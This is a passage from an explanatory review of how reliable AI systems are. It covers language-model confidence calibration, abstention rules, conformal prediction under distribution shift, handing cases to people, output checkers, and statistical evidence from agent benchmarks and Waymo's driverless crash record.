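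On familiar kinds of question, this cut the calibration error to 8.3%, compared with 19.7% for token probabilities. AUROC rose only from 65.5% to 68.5%, far below the 83.6% for agreement with a hundred answers. The researchers then trained the method on one group of languages and tested it on another, and did the same with different sets of maths problems and general questions. The table gives calibration errors:

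| Signal | Other languages | Other maths problems | Other general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 13.5% | 10.1% | 29.0% |
| Stated confidence | 17.5% | 13.5% | 39.8% |
| Token probabilities, adjusted using agreement | 8.1% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| Classifier trained on agreement | 7.6% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 4.5% | 3.5% | 14.1% |

Among methods that needed only one answer, the classifier did best in every column, but it barely beat raw token probabilities on unfamiliar maths problems, where its error was about twice the 4.6% it had on familiar ones. Adjusting token probabilities made them worse when the maths problems changed, presumably because token probability and agreement were related differently in the two sets. The classifier is mathematically guaranteed to be calibrated, but only for predicting agreement and only without distribution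 shift. If a model repeats the same wrong answer, the classifier learns to give that answer high confidence.

### When confidence reveals difficulty

A confidence signal might carry over better if it reflected how hard a problem is in general, and not just one model's habits. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, using two sets of 500 maths problems. They defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of seven other models that got it wrong. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the signal puts problems in the same order as difficulty and 0 means no relationship:

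| Signal | First problem set | Second problem set | Only problems the model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average entropy of each token | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The last column, which averages over both sets, shows that the better signals detect a model's own mistakes and also tend to be higher on problems that the model solved and others did not. Disagreement across rewordings was also positively correlated with difficulty in reading comprehension, logic and a mix of academic subjects, for all three models tested there.

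These correlations are moderate, and difficulty for models is not the same as difficulty for people (the two correlated at 0.54 and 0.35 on the two problem sets). The rewording signal can also mislead about a particular answer. Qwen3-8B got one easy algebra problem wrong as originally worded but answered all seven rewordings correctly. The signal showed perfect consistency because it compares only the rewordings with each other. In another case, the program could not extract an answer from two of the seven responses and counted them as disagreements, so some apparent uncertainty may come from formatting.

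### How far confidence carries over

These results suggest that a language model's ability to judge when it is likely to be wrong carries over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. Agreement between its answers remains a useful sign of whether they are correct across many subjects, and training on one subject can make its stated confidence much more accurate on others. But the remaining error varies greatly between tasks, and a developer cannot determine it from the confidence scores alone.

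Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, found that good calibration on trivia did not carry over to questions about common misconceptions. They split each response into separate claims and estimated confidence in each one. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.6% on TriviaQA but 41.2% on TruthfulQA, the set about misconceptions. They attribute the larger error to confident wrong answers, but their figures point to underconfidence. As the method discarded more of GPT-4o's least confident answers, an average of only 0.2% of the remaining ones were wrong. A model that is almost always right can have such a large calibration error only if its confidence is too low.

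A single confidence score can also hide errors that would be easy to predict with more information. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. The wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, but adjusting the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones because they all have the same score. If a new task consisted entirely of questions on which the model makes this mistake, it would still report 80% confidence and get every answer wrong.

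## What can be done when a model is uncertain?

A confidence score prevents errors only if a low score changes what the system does next. The system might give no answer or several possible ones, pass the case to a person, or switch to a safer action. All of these have drawbacks, so developers need a rule for when to use them.

### When to abstain

Suppose a wrong answer costs £100 and abstaining costs £20, because somebody else then has to deal with the case. If an answer has a probability r of being wrong, giving it costs £100 × r on average, which is less than £20 when r is below 20%. In general, a system should:

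answer if chance of error < cost of abstaining / cost of an error

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published papers on it in 1957 and 1970. Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing wrong answers in tests of language models, which applies the same rule.

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. The table shows how this works for a perfectly calibrated model on 1,000 invented cases. The model is 99% confident in 600 cases, 90% in 200, 70% in 100 and 50% in 100.

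| Cases the model answers | Share answered | Errors | Accuracy when it answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 106 | 89.4% | £10,600 |
| Confidence of 70% or more | 90% | 56 | 93.8% | £7,600 |
| Confidence of 90% or more | 80% | 26 | 96.8% | £6,600 |
| Confidence of 99% | 60% | 6 | 99% | £8,600 |

Accuracy keeps rising as the model answers fewer cases, but the total cost is lowest where Chow's rule puts the threshold.

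The rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But small errors in the probabilities often do no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cost ratio of 0.2, the system answers whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%, so only errors that move the probability across the 80% threshold matter. A distribution shift can cause such errors. The invented cow-and-camel classifier still had 99.4% confidence in predictions that were right only half the time, so it would have answered all of those cases.

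### Conformal prediction

A model can also give a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, chooses these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that works with any trained classifier. For a rate of 90%, it could go like this:

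1. Take 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score: 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible answer, and include the answers that score no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, for example, a set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. A photograph that the model rates 55% fox, 30% dog and 15% cat gets the set "fox or dog", while one that it rates 95% fox gets "fox" alone.

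The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it does not exceed the threshold and the set includes the right answer. At any higher rank, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, and the set leaves the right answer out. The set therefore contains the right answer with a probability of 90/100, or possibly higher if there are ties.

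Researchers call this probability the coverage. It is an average over possible calibration sets, so with any particular set of 99 cases, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, the typical difference is about 1 point.

The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time even when the model is poor. If its scores were random noise, this would still be true, but only because each set would include about 90% of all possible answers. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score.

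### The guarantee is an average

Coverage can average 90% even if it is 95% on nine-tenths of cases and only 45% on the rest (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%). *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

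A guarantee for each individual patient is impossible without further assumptions. Earlier researchers had proved that, when patients differ in measurements that can take any value, a method with such a guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite average length. This is because the data cannot rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at exactly one patient's measurements.

Barber and colleagues proved that even a weaker guarantee requires very wide ranges. Suppose the ranges must be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients would meet this requirement. Even if every miss fell in a group containing 10% of patients, the ranges would be wrong for only 5% of that group. No method can meet the requirement with much narrower ranges. Developers who care about a few particular groups can instead calculate a separate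 threshold for each, if they have enough labelled cases from every group.

### Conformal prediction when conditions change

New cases are often not exchangeable with the calibration set. If only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can correct for it by giving each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = frequency of x in use / frequency of x in the calibration data

They then use the weighted scores to find the threshold. In the earlier delivery company example, the share of night images rose from 5% to 50%, so each night image gets a weight of 10 and each daytime image gets a weight of about 0.53.

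Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that the correct weights restore the coverage guarantee. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. An artificial shift lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 90.2% to 82.2%, and the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

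Reweighting makes the threshold less certain, because the threshold then depends heavily on a few cases. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. If the delivery company had 1,000 calibration images, 50 of them taken at night, the effective number would be only 190. Developers also need many unlabelled inputs from the new conditions to estimate the weights accurately, and the right answer for a given input must not have changed. If the calibration set contains no night images, reweighting cannot help. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same idea to label shift, with weights based on how common each answer is.

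When developers don't know what has changed, they can at least limit the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved that:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that developers choose in advance for calibration case i. The quantity dᵢ measures how much the probabilities of possible datasets would change if that case and the new one swapped places. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost. If the cases are independent but their distribution drifts over time, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

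Suppose the distance grows by 0.1 percentage points with each older case. With 99 equally weighted cases, the bound on lost coverage is 9.9 points, so a method that aims for 90% coverage guarantees only 80.1%. If each case instead gets 95% of the weight of the next newer one, the bound falls to 3.7 points, but the threshold becomes noisier because the effective number of cases drops below 40. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while a version with such weights stayed close to the target.

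A third approach is to adjust the threshold after each error. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the rule:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate is α, αₜ is the rate the method aims for at step t, and errₜ is 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α at 10% and the step size γ at 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises αₜ by 0.05 points. These changes balance only when one set in ten misses.

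The setting cannot drift indefinitely. If it falls below 0%, the sets include every answer and cannot miss, so it rises again. If it goes above 100%, the sets are empty and always miss, so it falls. Gibbs and Candès used this to prove that, if the setting starts at 10%, the miss rate over T predictions differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). After 10,000 predictions, this limit is 1.8 percentage points.

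This guarantee holds however the data change, even if an opponent chooses them, but it is weak. It hardly constrains the first few hundred predictions, and a program could meet it by giving every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Adaptive methods can also be slow to recover from a sudden change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that recovers faster by also revising past prediction errors. In one simulation with a 90% target, its ranges were 2.9 units wide and contained the true value 90.5% of the time, while those of four older versions were 3.9 to 6.3 units wide and contained it 91.4% to 95.8% of the time.

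| Method | Changes it handles | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | A new mix of inputs, or of answers | Accurate weights, and calibration cases of every kind |
| More weight on recent cases | Slow drift of any kind | Weights chosen in advance, and drift slow enough for them |
| Adaptive threshold | Any change, on average over a long period | The right answer after each prediction |

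### When the model's settings change

Coverage can also fall when the cases stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models without retraining them, changing only the temperature and the quantization, which is how precisely the computer stores a model's parameters. Companies often change these settings to save memory or computing time.

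Changing the temperature changes the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. For example, halving it turns probabilities of 88% and 12% for two answers into 98% and 2%. A rule that keeps every answer with a probability of at least 10% would keep both answers before the change but only one after it.

On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, this coverage averaged 63.9%, and it was 50.8% for the worst combinations. The drop was much smaller on some other tasks. On everyday-knowledge questions, for example, coverage fell from 91.2% to 82.7% on average.

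Developers who know which settings they will use can recalibrate for them. Otherwise, they can calculate a threshold for every combination of settings and use the largest. This restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger. Mixing calibration cases from all the combinations did not work, giving coverage of only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. The audit did not test large models or open-ended answers.

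### Handing cases to people

Abstaining helps only if whoever takes over does better. Breast screening provides good evidence that software can direct people's attention well. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every woman's images. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software first rated the images for risk. One radiologist then read images rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the trial's examinations had only one reader.

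*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors working with AI, reports that the trial's software group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that its radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the software group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths or how many harmless cancers doctors treated. The software also helped radiologists interpret the images, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of that help. A radiologist still read every woman's images, so the results are not evidence for leaving cases entirely to the software when it is confident.

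People may do worse on the cases a model hands over to them than on ordinary ones. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that models hand over a lopsided selection. Only 3.2% of the training images in a chest X-ray collection showed a collapsed lung. When three systems handed over about a tenth of all cases, they included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. This may be reasonable, because rare cases are harder for the model, but it changes the mix of cases the person sees.

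The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when most of the images were non-smooth. After a long run of the same answer, they were more likely to switch wrongly, which suggests they expected a more even mix. Overall accuracy was 75% with an even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The participants were not experts and got no feedback. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven.

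The number of cases handed to a person also matters, because fatigue can cause errors. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. The cost of abstaining in Chow's rule should therefore include the person's own errors. Suppose an error costs £100 and a person's time costs £5 per case. If a rested person is wrong 10% of the time, handing over a case costs £15 on average, so the model should answer when its chance of error is below 15%. If fatigue raises the person's error rate to 25%, that threshold rises to 30%.

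People who see the model's suggestion may also repeat its mistakes. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would get wrong. In another study, ten readers working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI system had missed, but only 39% when they saw its output, so the absence of a warning can evidently mislead people as much as a false warning.

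### Safe fallbacks

When no person can take over in time, a system can switch to an action that is acceptable in most situations. A driverless car can slow down and pull over. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) applies this idea to systems that rank or recommend things. When these systems abstain, they return to a default ranking or take no automatic action.

The harm a fallback does depends on the situation, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost of abstaining for each case. Pulling over does little harm on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane creates a new danger. If a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop on the quiet street, the car should stop there when the risk of a crash exceeds 0.1%. If stopping on the freeway is 50 times as harmful as stopping on the street, the car should stop on the freeway only when the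 risk exceeds 5%.

A fallback helps only if something triggers it. Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 despite whatever fallback they had.

A chatbot can ask a question when it lacks information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested this by withholding half of the user's last message in 50 conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer without flagging the gap in 6% of them, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. With so few conversations, the margins of error are wide, ranging from 17% to 42% for Gemini.

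### Monitoring and retraining

Some failures cannot be detected from any single case. Sánchez notes that hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently, and that nobody recognised in routine use how badly it performed. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not judge how often the alerts were right across a hospital.

Regular checks against the right answers can reveal such problems. Conformal prediction sets with 90% coverage should miss about ten right answers in a hundred, so a much higher count is a simple warning sign. If the true miss rate is 10%, 20 or more misses in 100 independent cases will happen in only about one check in 500. Monitoring the inputs alone takes less work and can reveal a new mix of cases, but it cannot show that the right answers have changed. Methods that adapt a model using only unlabelled inputs have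 the same limitation.

Retraining on recent data helps but may not be enough. Gibbs and Candès predicted how much stock prices would swing from one day to the next. They refitted their model every day to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, and took their conformal scores from the same period. For four of the 12 stocks they examined, a fixed 90% setting still clearly failed at times, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year periods strayed from 90% no more than would be expected by chance. A shorter training window would have let the model adjust to the crisis faster, but left it with less data.

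Stock prices are an easy case because the actual price is known the next day. A pedestrian detector may never receive a correction for a person it missed, and a hospital that gives antibiotics after an alert may not find out whether the patient would have developed sepsis without them.

### Checking the output

An independent check can catch errors that the model's confidence does not reveal. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones, so a model can fail thousands of times and still deliver only valid proofs, as happened with the mathematical results of 2026. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

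Most checks are less strict. Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is right, and the checker accepts all of these but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

share of accepted outputs that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Wrong outputs the checker accepts | Model right 1% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 99.999% |
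| None | 100% | 100% |

A checker that accepts 1% of wrong outputs is very useful when the model is usually right. But if the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of the outputs this checker accepts are wrong. Generating many attempts at a hard problem therefore works only with a nearly perfect checker. Software tests are often not accurate enough, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified showed.

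A second language model can check almost anything, but it may share the first one's mistakes or favour its own answers. GPT-5.5 judged the test with withheld medical information and also came second in it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* calls that ranking untrustworthy because the model had judged its own answers.

For many open-ended tasks, nobody has a reliable way to check a model's work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

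AI may also have helped doctors more with some tasks than with others because some of its answers are harder to check. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can quickly check a spot the AI has marked by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a randomised trial of difficult diagnoses, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have been unable to tell when the model was right, but the trial did not test this.

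## How reliable are current systems, and how can that be shown?

Checks and fallbacks reduce the harm from errors, but developers still need to know how often the whole system fails. The lower the failure rate, the more tests they need to demonstrate it.

### What a flawless record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible after a flawless record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

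(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 flawless trials, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have passed all 300 less than 5% of the time. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 flawless trials, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. If one trial fails, showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 trials in total.

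The trials must also resemble the cases in which the system will be used. If 1% of those cases involve fog, a representative test of 3,000 cases includes only about 30 in fog. If the system passes all 3,000, the test shows that its overall failure rate is below 0.1%, but only that its failure rate in fog is below about 10%. A test with no fog cases sets no upper limit on the failure rate in fog.

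Repeating the same test cases adds little evidence of reliability. GPT-6-Astra's 75 successes came from 25 different engineering problems, so we can conclude only that its failure rate on similar problems is below about 11%, rather than the 4% that 75 different problems would have supported.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before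 cars go on sale.

The distance required depends on which events are counted and the level of confidence wanted. Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead of deaths and gets 291 million miles, or 67 million for 50% confidence. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would have been enough to show that a system matched that rate.

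In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to the SystemSafety mailing list objects that this calculation is based only on the miles driven. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so test miles add to confidence they already have. For example, suppose earlier tests justify 90% confidence that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and leave a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule lowers that 10% to 1.4%. If the chance had started at 50%, it would still be 11%. Earlier evidence can therefore replace many miles of driving, but only if it is good. All these calculations also assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers keep changing the software.

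### Errors over many steps

A system that is reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with a probability of 99%, and a single error ruins the task, it completes 100 steps with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
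| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These numbers hold only if errors are independent and never corrected. In practice, errors often cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5% of its tasks and gets one step in five wrong on those, but makes no errors on the rest. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 95% of its 100-step tasks without an error.

Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, its success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Rabanser and colleagues tested a simple kind of recovery by making software tools fail 20% of the time. In the current scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 12 of 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy despite these faults. But agents may be worse at recovering from their own mistakes, because a failed tool usually returns an error message, while an agent that misreads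 a request gets no such message.

### Princeton's study of agents

The tool faults were one part of a broader study. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost |
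| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The final version of the study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, adding one model and six months to the draft's coverage. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. As in the draft, reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on customer service and almost not at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

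How slow this looks depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent in the tracker completes only 16.7% of its tasks but has a reliability score of 0.69 out of 1, which leaves little room for improvement. The most reliable agent completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. Its failure rate is 70% lower than the other agent's, and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58% smaller. By this comparison, reliability lags accuracy only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective, and they designed the measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the scores.

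They also corrected a mistake in the draft. Their formula for consistency of outcomes had given a task zero unless all five of an agent's runs had the same result. The new formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so four successes in five now score 0.36. Scores ranged from 30% to 75% in the draft and now range from 55% to 87% in the tracker. Part of that change comes from newer models and other fixes.

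Calibration again improved in recent models, but discrimination improved only on customer-service tasks. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence would barely help a user find the 20% of tasks it failed. Rewording a request also still lowers accuracy, to between 76% and 96% of its normal level depending on the agent.

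Faulty tests can distort these results too. The researchers left out 24 of the 50 original customer-service tasks because they contained errors. Nearly all the agents then seemed better calibrated, because the errors had caused some confident, correct work to be marked wrong. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file on the test computer or in online copies of the test, so the researchers blocked access to both before running the final version.

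Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not prove very high reliability. By the rule of three, completing 191 different tasks without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1.6%. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, argue that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising at a constant rate, but they expect progress to slow, with the step from 99% to 99.9% about as hard as the one from 90% to 99%.

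### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Agent tasks are often difficult, so some failures are expected. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) looks for failures on easy questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

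The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and given four tries they could solve every family. When every answer in a family had to be right, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable under this rule, because four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being correct will all be correct only 89% of the time.

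Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. It therefore does not fix every kind of unreliability, because it cannot easily make up for a detail the model missed.

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure seemed absurd. The results therefore do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Even if models failed only one easy question in a thousand, a test built this way would still consist largely of questions that models have trouble with. The rule also favors questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which makes inconsistency look more common than it is.

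The test still reveals weaknesses in leading models that ordinary scores can hide, but it doesn't establish that people would do better under the same rule. Although Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can complete, a person who had to count mugs and read neon letters repeatedly would presumably make some mistakes too.

### Do larger models become less reliable?

Zhou and colleagues argued in 2024 that scale makes language models less reliable. They found that larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, answered more questions correctly but also gave wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering. The models made errors at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. Those models are now old, and whether a model answers or abstains depends on its training as well as its size. GPT-5-mini, for instance, often declined to answer SimpleQA questions.

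In the Princeton results, larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. This variation matters more to a company that needs to predict costs or audit each action than to a user who only needs the right result.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes a stronger claim, that errors snowball faster in bigger models. The study checked the factual claims in long answers by open models from three families. For the Qwen3 family on one of the tests, LongFact++, it gives the share of false or unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative increase by the end, from which the last column follows:

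| Parameters | Errors at the start | Relative increase | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model's error rate rises the most in relative terms from the start to the end of an answer, although the 4-billion-parameter model's rises by more percentage points. The largest model still makes the fewest errors at both points, so it is "less reliable" only in the sense that its error rate grows proportionally faster within an answer. On the two other tests, the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse overall than the 14-billion-parameter one, though both did far better than the smallest.

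The study does show that errors are not independent. In answers that mixed true and false claims, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make a false claim after a false one as after a true one, and the 8-billion-parameter model was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate after a mistake. After a true claim, the next was false 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one, which implies error rates of about 80% and 50% after a false claim.

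Snowballing also makes later errors harder to detect, because a model that has written something false can continue confidently from there. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, was about 30% lower on follow-on errors than on the first error in a run. These later errors can be reduced without changing the model's size. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer a weaker one away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, and this removed 35% to 74% of the later false claims across six models.

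### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence of high reliability in everyday use comes from driverless cars. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

The company's crash data come from reports that it must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82%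 less common, and the company does not apply the correction to those. The method is similar to that of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night, and it covers cities that get little snow. Its human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Braking seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the IIHS study of ordinary cars found that pedestrian braking was associated with only 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer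 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

Sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be a tougher comparison than the average driver, but nobody knows their crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive under those conditions. To match Waymo's cars, these drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, supports the main result. Researchers read the federal crash reports, removed duplicates and judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer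 crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison depends on the researchers' judgments about which crashes to count and on mileage that Waymo supplied.

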